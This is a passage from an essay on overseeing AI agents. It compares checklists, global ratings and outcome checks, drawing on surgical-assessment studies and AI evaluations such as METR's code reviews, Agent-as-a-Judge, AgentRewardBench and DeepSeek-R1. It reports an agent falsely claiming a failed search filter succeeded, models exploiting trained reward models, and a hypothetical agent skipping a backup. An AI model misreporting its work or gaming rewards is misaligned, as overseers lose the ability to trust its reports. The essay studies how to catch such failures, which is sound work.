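METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic tests of agents' work with review by people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its attempts.

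METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions, one per task, and judged that none was ready to use as it stood. Four had passed the automatic tests. Of these, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke rules about formatting or similar matters, and one failed to do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one.

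Most of these faults are less serious than a missing backup, and both projects have very high standards. A small company might have used some of the code. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written it, and there were only four successful runs.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) describes a larger comparison. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes had untidy code, while others broke something else or did not solve the original problem.

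The maintainers were inconsistent too. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After the correction, approval was still on average 24 percentage points lower than the tests' pass rate. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so much of their inconsistency seems to have been about how good a change had to be to be approved.

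The tests rarely seemed to reject good work. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one. This suggests that automatic tests miss faults much more often than they penalise unusual solutions, although 27 problems is a small sample.

METR's results show that experts can find serious faults in work that passes an automatic test, but they don't settle the choice between checklists and global ratings. In the 2025 comparison, reviewers used a short checklist that needs an expert to fill it in. They marked five kinds of fault as present or absent and accepted only submissions with none. In both comparisons, reviewers judged the finished code, not the trajectory, which is closer to inspecting a sewn bowel than to watching the surgeon sew it. Much stronger models have also come out since Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model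 in the later comparison, and METR gave the agents no chance to respond to criticism as a human programmer would.

### Model judges that inspect the work

Companies can't ask an expert to read every run. They could instead give the whole trajectory to a model judge and ask for a verdict, perhaps using a form like the one above. But a judge that only reads the trajectory may have no way to check what the agent reports, such as that the copy matches the original.

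Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, gave the judge tools to investigate. Their judge first maps the files in a project and how they depend on one another. It then finds and reads the files relevant to a requirement, searches the trajectory, if available, for further evidence, and decides whether the agent met the requirement.

They tested it on 55 tasks in which agents had to build small AI programs, with 365 requirements in all. Three human experts judged the same work independently and then argued until they agreed. The table shows how often each kind of judge matched the experts' final decisions, across three agent systems:

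| Judge | Agreement with the experts' final decisions |
|---|---|
| Model that could not investigate | 60–84% |
| Judge with tools | 84–92% |
| One human expert | 76–93% |
| Majority vote of the three experts | 94–95% |

The tools clearly helped. For one of the agent systems, a judge that could only answer questions about the requirements matched the experts 65% of the time. Adding the map of the project raised this to 76%, reading files to 82%, and finding the relevant files to 90%. Searching the trajectory added nothing. The judge with tools cost about $31 for the whole test, while Zhuge and colleagues estimate that the experts' 86.5 hours would have cost about $1,300 at $15 an hour, which is far less than real experts would usually charge.

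The judge investigates as an expert might, but it answers a list of yes/no questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence for letting judges investigate than for having them give overall ratings. The requirements also described what the finished program should do, so a judge could agree with the experts on every requirement without noticing that an agent had worked recklessly.

On a wider range of tasks, judges with tools still make many mistakes. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 516 trajectories from 155 tasks, including web searches, office documents and databases. For the database tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the database's final state, which the judge could then query.

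Each judge's score was its F1, which combines the share of approved runs that really succeeded with the share of successful runs that the judge approved. Giving the judges tools raised their average F1 by 0.13, to 0.72. If both shares were 0.72, more than one in four approved runs would have failed. The judges were also assessing whether the agent had completed the task. A judge of the database move could use the same tools to look for a backup file and try restoring it.

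Models may be weaker still when there is no definite answer to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. METR's report on these tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. For now, a model's view that an agent showed good judgement deserves less trust than its report that a file is missing.

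### Bias and the halo effect

Critics of global ratings worry that an overall impression can hide prejudice or favouritism. One form of this is the halo effect, where one good quality raises an assessor's opinion of everything else. A surgeon with quick, graceful hands might get high marks for planning, or an agent that writes a clear final report might get high marks for care.

Results from the OSATS form are consistent with a halo effect. Hiemstra and colleagues found that scores within a single form varied so little that the separate scales added limited information. The very high correlation between OSATS and GOALS could have the same cause, because the same surgeons filled in both forms. But good surgeons may really be good at most of the skills assessed. Researchers could test which explanation is right by having different assessors score different scales without seeing one another's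 marks.

The people who used the form also had doubts about its objectivity. In Hiemstra and colleagues' survey, residents gave it a median of 2 and supervisors a median of 3 on a scale from 1 (subjective) to 5 (objective), and nobody gave it a 5.

Supporters reply that assessors can reduce these problems without giving up overall judgement, for example by describing each level in words. The Intercollegiate Surgical Curriculum Programme (ISCP), which runs the curriculum for surgical training in Britain, uses descriptions instead of numbers in one of its global ratings. It argues that different trainers will use descriptions more consistently than bare numbers, which are open to wider interpretation. The Leiden results suggest that descriptions are not enough, because supervisors who had the same descriptions and instructions still gave widely varying scores.

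A second remedy is to hide information that might sway the assessor. Sanmoto and colleagues' assessors watched anonymised videos, and METR's maintainers didn't know who had written the code. This should be easier with agents than with surgeons, because a company can remove the model's name, the agent's summary of its own work and the final result from a trajectory. Hiding the result would guard against the bias that Caplan and colleagues found among anaesthesiologists, although a crash at the end of a trajectory would be hard to hide.

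The third is to use several assessors. At the hospital in Hiroshima that used OSATS during real operations, 12 surgeons assessed ten trainees, so no trainee depended on one supervisor's opinion. In Zhuge and colleagues' experiment, one expert's decisions about one agent system differed from the final ones 24% of the time, but the majority vote of all three differed only 6% of the time. The arithmetic is simple if the assessors make mistakes independently. When each of three assessors is right 80% of the time, the majority is right with probability:

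0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Three copies of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a company would gain less by asking one model three times than by asking three different models or adding a person.

Model judges may also have something like a halo effect. Zhuge and colleagues gave their judge a memory of its earlier decisions, but this made it less accurate because one mistake could lead to others, so they left the memory out. A judge filling in the seven-scale form might likewise do better if it scored each scale in a fresh session, without access to its earlier scores.

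Sim and colleagues point out that a global rating is also hard to defend if a candidate appeals. They suggest that examiners write comments, especially about borderline candidates. A judge of the database agent could cite the commands behind each score, so an engineer who disagreed could look them up in the trajectory.

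## The case for judging by results

The company that owns the database wants it to work on the new server, and its customers will never ask how the agent moved it. Patients also want to get better, and care about a surgeon's technique mainly because it helps them do so. Supporters of outcome-based oversight add that judging by results leaves the surgeon or agent free to find a better method than anyone has listed. Judgments of results also depend less on the assessor's taste. Two engineers who may disagree about whether a run was reckless will rarely disagree about whether the website loads.

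### Codman's end result idea

Ernest Codman, a surgeon in Boston in the early twentieth century, built a system on this argument and damaged his career with it. *The End Results of Health Care* (Donabedian, 1989) describes his simple idea that a hospital should follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment worked and, if it didn't, find out why. Codman gave each patient a card for the symptoms, diagnosis, treatment and complications, with space for the result each year afterwards. A committee of trustees, administrators and doctors would search the cards for the cause of each disappointing result. *A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918), a magazine's review of one of Codman's pamphlets, estimates that a surgical service with 50 to 100 beds could do this in an hour a week.

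Codman objected to hospitals that promoted surgeons by seniority or family connections. In 1914 he resigned from Massachusetts General Hospital and immediately applied to return as its chief surgeon, arguing that his patients had done better than other surgeons' patients. This made him unpopular. At his own small hospital he published the results of 337 cases, with the probable causes of his failures. He also suggested that patients should pay only if they got well, and offered to work on those terms.

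He also kept a list of conditions he would no longer accept because his records showed that he treated them badly. A company could likewise stop giving an agent the kinds of task at which it has failed.

However, Codman did not judge by results alone. As Donabedian points out, Codman treated a bad result only as a reason to examine the care. His list of possible causes included poor technique, poor judgement, a wrong diagnosis, lack of equipment, an incurable disease and accidents that nobody knew how to prevent. *In Memorium* quotes him as finding that routine follow-up drew attention to faults in the hospital's knowledge, technique and organisation.

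Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good result. For Codman it was "the satisfied and relieved patient", but a surgeon may be pleased with a shoulder that the patient still finds painful. *Assessing Physician and Patient Agreement* notes that it remains unclear whether doctors and patients define success the same way after orthopaedic treatment. Judging by results therefore still involves judgement, but people can make that judgement once, in advance, instead of separately for every performance.

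### Making results comparable

Codman had no statistical method to adjust for some surgeons having sicker patients than others. He could do without one because he considered each case individually, but anyone who compares surgeons by their death rates needs one. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* (Rankin, Brand and Wiznia, 2020) cites a study of six surgeons at one institution in which the quarter of patients at highest risk accounted for 83% of the deaths, and one surgeon had significantly more high-risk patients than the others.

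Risk adjustment corrects results for how difficult the cases were. Analysts use past operations to estimate each patient's risk from facts such as age and other illnesses. They add up these risks to get the number of deaths they would expect, then divide the observed number by it. Suppose routine operations carry a 2% risk of death and difficult ones 20%, and two surgeons each do 100 operations:

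| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine operations | 80 | 95 |
| Difficult operations | 20 | 5 |
| Expected deaths | 80 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.20 = 5.6 | 95 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.20 = 2.9 |
| Observed deaths | 5 | 4 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 0.89 | 1.38 |

Surgeon A lost more patients than surgeon B but fewer than expected, while surgeon B lost more than expected. With so few deaths, the difference could easily be luck. The adjustment also accounts only for recorded risks. If surgeon B's routine patients were frailer than their notes suggest, the ratio is unfair to surgeon B.

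Developers can compare agents more easily in testing, because they can give every agent the same tasks. Once the agents were at work, developers would need risk adjustment, especially if a company gave its hardest jobs to its best agent. They could estimate an agent's expected number of failures from how other agents had done on similar jobs.

### Following results case by case

If a surgeon begins the year well and then gets worse, a ratio for the whole year can hide the decline. A cumulative sum chart shows it sooner. In 1994 the London heart surgeon Marc de Leval and colleagues used this method to study a cluster of deaths among newborn babies who had heart surgery.

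In a simple risk-adjusted version, the analyst starts at zero and adds the observed result minus the expected risk after every operation. A death counts as 1 and a survival as 0:

| Operation | Expected risk | Result | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | Survived | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.20 | Survived | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | Died | +0.95 | +0.73 |
| 4 | 0.10 | Survived | −0.10 | +0.63 |
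| 5 | 0.02 | Died | +0.98 | +1.61 |

The line stays near zero if the surgeon's results are about as good as expected, and rises if they are persistently worse. A hospital can decide in advance how far the line may rise before someone investigates.

Driessen, Wallwiener and colleagues (2016), in *Hospital versus individual surgeon's performance in laparoscopic hysterectomy*, drew charts like this for 12 surgeons who had done 1,618 keyhole operations to remove the womb at a German hospital. They adjusted every outcome for the weight of the womb, blood loss also for body mass index, and complications also for earlier abdominal surgery. One surgeon's line for operating time kept climbing, and after 146 operations it was 2,267 minutes above expectation, or about 16 minutes per operation. The hospital's overall line looked good because two faster surgeons made up for the slow one.

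The same surgeon's patients lost a total of 915 millilitres more blood than expected, but that is only about 6 millilitres each, far too little to matter to a patient, so someone still has to decide whether a rising line on the chart is important. Driessen and colleagues calculated the expected results from the same 1,618 operations, so their charts compare the surgeons with one another and can't show whether the hospital as a whole performed well.

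Surgeons sometimes improve when they see their own results, though the evidence is mixed. Rankin and colleagues describe a study in which urologists received reports every six months on how often they had left cancer at the edge of the tissue they removed. The surgeons' results improved, including those of all five whose results had been worse than their department's average. Some of that improvement may have been chance, since a run of bad results often ends by itself. Similar reports on wound infections were followed by fewer infections in one study but not in others.

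A company could keep the same chart for an agent and mark when the underlying model changed. If the line rose after an update, engineers would know which runs to read first.

### Checking what an agent leaves behind

Developers often judge an agent's result by checking the state it leaves a system in. In τ-bench, the benchmark with simulated airline and shop customers, a program compares the database at the end of a run with the state it should be in. For the customer who wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of the order, the program would check that only the hose had been cancelled. An agent that cancelled everything would fail, however helpful its messages were, while one that reached the right state through an unusual series of commands would pass.

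Developers check an agent's code by running a suite of tests. Some tests fail before the agent's change, and if they pass afterwards, that shows the agent fixed the problem. Others passed before, and if they still pass, that shows the agent didn't break anything they cover. The tests usually give the same result whoever runs them, and they cost far less than an expert's time.

People who write tests have to think of everything that matters about the result, much as those who write checklists have to think of every essential step. But it is often easier to describe a working database than all the good ways of moving one.

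### Rewards that a program can verify

If a program can check a result, developers can use the check as a reward in training. The company DeepSeek did this on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a language model on problems in mathematics, coding and logic without first showing it worked solutions prepared for this purpose. A program compared the model's final answer with the correct one, or ran its code on test cases. The model also got a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself.

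For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and all have the correct format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, the rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

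The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on an American school mathematics competition. It also began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek did not specifically reward these habits. The company had suspected that human examples would hold the model back, partly because people's written solutions often leave out the checking. The model's new habits are good evidence that training on results can produce useful methods that nobody has specified.

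But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the results slightly worse. An overseer who wants readable reasoning may therefore have to accept a small loss in performance.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not relying on them. First, individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, the steps are hard to check, because models may label them badly and people can't label enough of them. Third, the model in training learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the process.

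The last reason, reward hacking, applies to any trained judge, whether it scores steps or results. DeepSeek avoided trained outcome reward models for reasoning problems for the same reason. The objection doesn't apply to a fixed program that checks a step, such as whether an agent ran a backup command. DeepSeek's experience therefore supports fixed checks over trained judges more clearly than it supports judging results over judging steps. The company also found process reward models good at picking the best of several answers, as Lightman and colleagues had.

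Many tasks have no result that a program can check. To make R1 more helpful in general conversation, DeepSeek used a reward model trained on preferences between answers. It used this model only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. R1 is also nearly two years old and could not use tools such as search engines, so it is better evidence about reasoning than about agents.

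### Learning which steps matter from results alone

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, having only a single score at the end of a long run is less of a disadvantage than it seems. A common argument for scoring each step is that a final score doesn't show which actions led to it.

They consider a learner with a fixed collection of recorded runs. Under process supervision, the learner sees the reward for each step, while under outcome supervision it sees only the total for each run. In their method, the learner estimates step rewards that add up as closely as possible to the known totals, then treats these estimates as the actual step rewards. For example, if runs with a backup step total 3 points and otherwise identical runs without one total 2, the learner can infer that the backup is worth 1 point.

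When the learner uses these estimates to predict how well a new policy will do, the error is, up to a constant factor, at most:

H^1.5 × √(C × log(R/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of recorded runs, R is the number of possible reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a given state to how often that happens in the recorded runs.

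The result matters because C refers to single actions, not whole runs. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, the state is the step number, and actions in the recorded runs were chosen at random. Any given complete run would turn up about once in a million runs (2^20 = 1,048,576). But each action turns up in half the runs, so C is only 2 for a policy that always takes the same action at a given step. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a similar toy problem to prove a lower bound for learning from outcomes.

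Longer runs still require more data. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the H term by about 2.8, and offsetting that would take eight times as many runs. Under the theorem, outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The recorded runs include the actions the new policy would take, in the states where it would take them.
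- The true reward function is among those the learner considers.
- The state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.
- The total for a run is the sum of the true rewards for its steps.

The first is a serious problem for language models. Their state is usually all the text so far, so the last state contains the whole run. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering single actions is then essentially as hard as covering complete runs. In the toy problem, C would rise from 2 to about a million, and the guarantee would be of little use. The same presumably applies to an agent whose state is its full trajectory.

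The theorem also covers only learning from existing records. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that try things out for themselves, and presents a method that learns efficiently from totals under similar conditions. But it also constructs two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed to learn from totals grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, the number grows only as the square. Step scores can therefore have a real advantage, though these problems were designed to show it.

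For the database agent, the last assumption matters most. If the only reward is one point for a working database, every successful run totals 1, with or without a backup. The agent will learn that a backup is worth nothing, except in the rare runs where a fault makes it necessary. The theorem is about how fast an agent can learn from a total, assuming that the total includes everything people care about.

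The same limit applies to step scores that a program works out from results. In the earlier example, 14 of 16 continuations succeeded after one step and only 3 of 16 after the next, so the second step changed the chance of success by 3/16 − 14/16 = −0.69. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding each step by this change leads to the same best policy as rewarding the result. (Rewarding each step by the success rate itself can lead to a worse one.)

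### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to being a field where checking the result is enough. With a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written is proved, no matter whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first. The overseer doesn't need to be able to find the proof, or even follow it.

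The kernel checks every step of a formal proof, but the overseer can ignore how the author found the proof. That is usually safe in mathematics because a failed attempt at a proof does no damage.

Someone still has to check that the formal theorem means what it should. In Lean, for instance, 2 minus 3 is 0 if both are natural numbers, which can't be negative. An author who overlooks this may prove something different from what they intended. But a theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so a mathematician can check the statement and leave the proof to the kernel.

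### What counts as the database agent's result?

The agent that skipped the backup passes if the result means a working website, but a supporter of judging by results can call that a poor definition, because the company also wanted its data to be safe. A fuller definition could include a test of whether the company can recover the data without the new server. Suppose the first agent took no backup and also let the old server go, while the second locked the old server and kept it:

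| Check at the end of the run | Agent that took no backup | Agent that locked and kept the old server |
|---|---|---|
| The website works | Pass | Pass |
| The new database contains every record | Pass | Pass |
| Engineers can recover every record without the new server | Fail | Pass |

The third check catches the missing backup without requiring any particular command, so it also passes the second agent.

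An agent could still pass all three checks in this definition by moving the database before backing it up, even though the data would have been at risk throughout the move. The company could require a backup dated before the copying began, but that would really be a rule about the order of steps.

Alternatively, developers could rehearse the move on a replica of the system and make a disk fail at a random moment. An agent with a good backup would always recover every record. An agent without one would lose data in some rehearsals, so its recklessness would show in its results. Surgeons can't test one another this way on patients. But developers have to think of the disk failure first, and an engineer who thinks of that would probably have put the backup on a checklist too.

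## Do assessors agree with one another?

Studies by medical educators give mixed results on whether assessors agree more closely over a checklist than over a global rating. Most people would expect closer agreement over a checklist, and medical educators have often assumed it. An engineer who reads the database agent's trajectory can check whether it contains a backup command, which seems much less open to dispute than whether the agent worked carefully.

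### Results from surgical examinations

*Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* found that agreement between examiners averaged 0.64 to 0.72. Internal consistency, the extent to which the parts of an examination rank people alike, was 0.61 to 0.74 for global ratings on both live animals and bench models, and for the checklist on live animals. Only the global ratings distinguished residents at different levels of training, but the study had just twenty residents at three levels, so the checklists could have missed a real difference.

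Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, tested 53 residents, who had one to six years of training, at eight stations. Two surgeons scored each performance, one with a checklist followed by a global rating and the other with a global rating alone. Reliability across stations was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the global rating that followed it and 0.85 for the global rating alone. The researchers concluded that filling in a checklist first had not improved the global rating. The checklist score explained 58% of the variation in residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%.

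Reliability across stations is different from agreement between assessors. If residents who sewed bowel well were often bad at patching veins, their scores would vary between stations even with two examiners who agreed perfectly about every performance. Only one surgeon at each station in Regehr's study used the checklist, so the study can't show how closely two surgeons' checklist scores would have matched.

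A systematic review by Ilgen and colleagues (2015), the subject of Sherbino's *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*, reports the different kinds of reliability separately. It covers 45 studies in which assessors used both forms on simulated tasks, about two-thirds of them surgical or endoscopic:

| Average reliability | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Between assessors | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
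| Between items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Assessors agreed with one another about equally well whether they used checklists or global ratings. Global ratings were more consistent from station to station, perhaps because the scales stay the same while each station needs its own checklist. The high consistency between items in the global ratings is less impressive, since a halo effect would also produce it. Scores on the two forms correlated at 0.76, so the forms mostly ranked people in a similar order.

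### Why the task matters

Washing and dressing for an operation is close to an ideal task for a checklist. In *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing*, Canton, Foley and colleagues (2022) gave two surgeons a list of 22 steps to mark as done or not done, such as removing jewellery and wetting the hands without touching the tap. The surgeons scored 52 students and trainees from videos they could pause and rewind. The reliability of the total score was 0.99. The surgeons agreed least about whether people had scrubbed their nails, perhaps because nails are easy to scrub half-heartedly.

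In emergency care, the checklist was much less reliable. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) studied 144 Dutch residents, each of whom treated one simulated patient. Eight assessors later scored videos of 22 of them. On the checklist, they marked whether the resident had made each critical decision, such as giving oxygen, correctly and in time. One assessor's score had a reliability of 0.30 for correctness and 0.39 for timing, compared with 0.50 for a global rating out of ten. The assessors came from several branches of medicine, including surgery and anaesthesia, and disagreed about which checklist items were relevant.

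In a study of heart ultrasound, a checklist was much more reliable than a global rating, apparently because the experts agreed almost perfectly about which images existed but only moderately about how good they were. Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013), in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, had 45 doctors scan the same healthy man, and two experts scored the saved images from ten of the scans. Reliability was 0.95 for the checklist and 0.61 for a global rating on a single five-point scale. The checklist graded each image on several features and gave zero for any missing image, so the total depended heavily on how many images the doctor had saved. When the researchers used average scores instead of totals, the checklist's reliability fell to 0.66.

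Much of the difference between these results comes from what the assessors had to decide. Anyone watching a video can check whether someone touched a tap, but it is a matter of medical opinion whether a doctor made the right decision for a seriously ill patient, even on a yes-or-no form. The database checklist contains both kinds of item. "Take a backup" is easy to check, but two engineers could disagree about how thoroughly the agent had to "compare the copy with the original".

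Reliability also depends on how much the performers really differ. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 4 points for residents' true skill and 2 points for noise, which gave a reliability of 0.80. If the standard deviation of true skill were only 2 points, reliability would fall to 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.50, even with equally good examiners. Canton and colleagues' participants ranged from beginners, with a median score of 9 out of 22, to experienced trainees, with a median of 21.5. Dankbaar and colleagues' residents were all at a similar stage of training, which probably explains part of the low reliability in that study. Similarly, an assessor who can easily tell a strong agent from a weak one may be unable to rank two strong ones.

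Assessors can score emergency care consistently under the right conditions. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating* reports reliability between assessors above 0.9 for both checklists and global rating forms in simulated pediatric emergencies. The researchers emphasize testing the forms and training the assessors.

### How many assessors are enough?

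When several assessors score the same performance, averaging their scores cancels out some of their individual errors. The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for this in 1910. If one assessor's score has reliability r, the average of n assessors' scores has reliability:

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If a single assessor's reliability, r, is 0.5, the average of four assessors' scores has a reliability of 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.80, and the average of ten has a reliability of 10 × 0.5 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 0.91. Going from one assessor to four adds 0.30, while going from four to ten adds only 0.11.

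Dankbaar and colleagues likewise calculated that their global rating would need four assessors to reach 0.80, while their checklist would need five for timing and 13 for correctness. The Dutch course normally uses one assessor, or two if a resident is retaking the test. Residents who fail twice cannot start work in an emergency department.

### Why more cases often help more

Four assessors can agree that an agent handled one database move very well, but the agent may still do badly on the next. Generalizability theory deals with this by dividing the variation in scores among its sources. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses it to compare people and models as markers of essays. For agents, the sources would be:

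- the performer, because some agents are better overall
- the case, because some moves are harder
- the assessor, because some engineers are stricter
- combinations of these, such as an agent that is unusually good at one kind of move, or an engineer who likes one agent's style
- everything else, including chance

If all the agents face the same cases and the same assessors, a hard case or a strict assessor affects them all equally and doesn't change their ranking. The reliability of the ranking is then:

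P / (P + PC/c + PA/a + E/(c × a))

P is the variance from real differences between agents. PC is the variance from agents doing better on some cases than others, PA is the variance from assessors favouring particular agents, and E is what remains. Each of a assessors scores all c cases. Suppose P is 10, PC is 8, PA is 2 and E is 4:

| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One case, one assessor | 10 / (10 + 8 + 2 + 4) | 0.42 |
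| One case, four assessors | 10 / (10 + 8 + 0.5 + 1) | 0.51 |
| Four cases, one assessor | 10 / (10 + 2 + 2 + 1) | 0.67 |
| Four cases, each with its own assessor | 10 / (10 + 2 + 0.5 + 1) | 0.74 |

Every design except the first requires four scores for each agent, but reliability is much higher when those scores are spread over four cases. Adding assessors to a single case cannot raise reliability above 10 / 18 = 0.56, because they all watch the same performance. If agents have to reach a fixed pass mark, differences in assessor strictness and case difficulty also count as errors, because an agent could fail just for getting a strict assessor or a hard case.

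These variances are invented, but cases often do matter more than assessors. In the study of simulated emergencies with children, most of the variation came from the performers and from how their performance changed between cases. Dankbaar and colleagues note that scores on different cases rarely correlate above 0.3. If the correlation were 0.2, an assessment would need 16 cases to reach a reliability of 0.80, according to the Spearman–Brown formula applied to cases instead of assessors. By the same formula, the checklists in Regehr's examination would have needed about 17 stations to match the reliability of 0.89 that global ratings reached with eight.

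Even the OSATS scores on live animals and bench models correlated at only 0.69 to 0.72 after the researchers corrected for noise. That correlation is high, but the two formats still shared only about half of their variation.

*Assessing the surgical skills of trainees in the operating theatre* (Beard, Marriott and colleagues, 2011) studied 437 real operations by 85 trainees in Sheffield. Procedure-based assessment, which uses a separate form for each type of operation, needed three assessors' judgements of the same type of operation to pass a reliability of 0.8, while OSATS needed five. Both were less reliable across a mix of operations. A form for non-technical skills, such as communication and decision-making, needed six judgements for one type of operation but only eight for a mix. These skills therefore seem to carry over better from one type of operation to another.

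Beard and colleagues suggest that specialties using OSATS consider switching to procedure-based assessment, but their comparison is hard to interpret because only obstetrics and gynaecology used OSATS. In that specialty, procedure-based assessment could not reach a reliability of 0.8 with any practical number of assessments, while in the others it needed only two. Obstetrics and gynaecology also had a much higher proportion of trainees with training concerns (42%, against 4% elsewhere), and its assessments were more often for making decisions about trainees than for teaching them.

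Adding cases is much easier with agents than with surgeons, because a developer can have an agent move 50 different test databases overnight. Moving the same database 50 times would also reduce the effect of luck, but it would not show how the agent handles an unfamiliar one.

### How well do model judges agree with people?

A model judge can replace a person only if it scores trajectories much as people do. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories from agents using websites for tasks such as shopping or managing office work. Six experts judged whether each run had succeeded, risked unwanted side effects or repeated actions without making progress. For one agent's runs on one benchmark, a second expert also judged success and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time.

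Two people sometimes agree by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts considered about 42% of this agent's runs successful. Two people who each approved 42% of runs at random would agree 0.42² + 0.58² = 51% of the time. The observed agreement was 89.3%, so kappa is about (0.893 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.78.

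Lù and colleagues then tested 12 model judges. Even the most precise judge was right about only 69.8% of the runs it approved, according to the experts. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. One check accepted only the name of a national park, so it would reject a full sentence containing the correct name.

Judges were far worse at detecting side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time, so an overseer using it to find reckless runs would spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

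Many of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's own account. One agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Mistakes like this won't necessarily average out over many runs. On the WebArena benchmark, experts gave a success rate of 42% to an agent based on GPT-4o and 33% to one based on Qwen2.5-VL. A GPT-4o judge gave them 50% and 53%, which reversed their order.

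These models are now old, and judges can avoid some of these mistakes by using tools to inspect the work. In AJ-Bench, Shi and colleagues tested two newer models with and without tools. With tools, GPT-5-mini's F1 score rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.64 to 0.77. However, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, so a better model can make up for the lack of them. On the database tasks, tools raised GPT-5-mini's score by only 0.02. More reasoning did not always help either, as GPT-5-mini scored 0.76 with medium reasoning effort and 0.74 with high.

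AJ-Bench measures how well judges agree with labels that come partly from scripts and models. Scripts produced the original labels for its database and office tasks, and people then checked them. For 27 of the 516 trajectories, the labels came from a majority vote of six models, so a judge that made the same mistakes as those models would get credit for them.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared judges with people in much more detail. They divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals and collected 67,264 labels from people. For each step of a trajectory, an annotator recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether it was feasible, and whether the step made progress towards it or completed it. Labelling took 5 to 20 hours per task. A reviewer labelled the same steps independently before the two compared their answers.

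The table shows kappa for the two people, and how well a person and the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the final labels. The match is an F1 score out of 100, averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers:

| Question about each step | Kappa between two people | Person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 0.99 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.85 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
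| Does the step make progress? | 0.87 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
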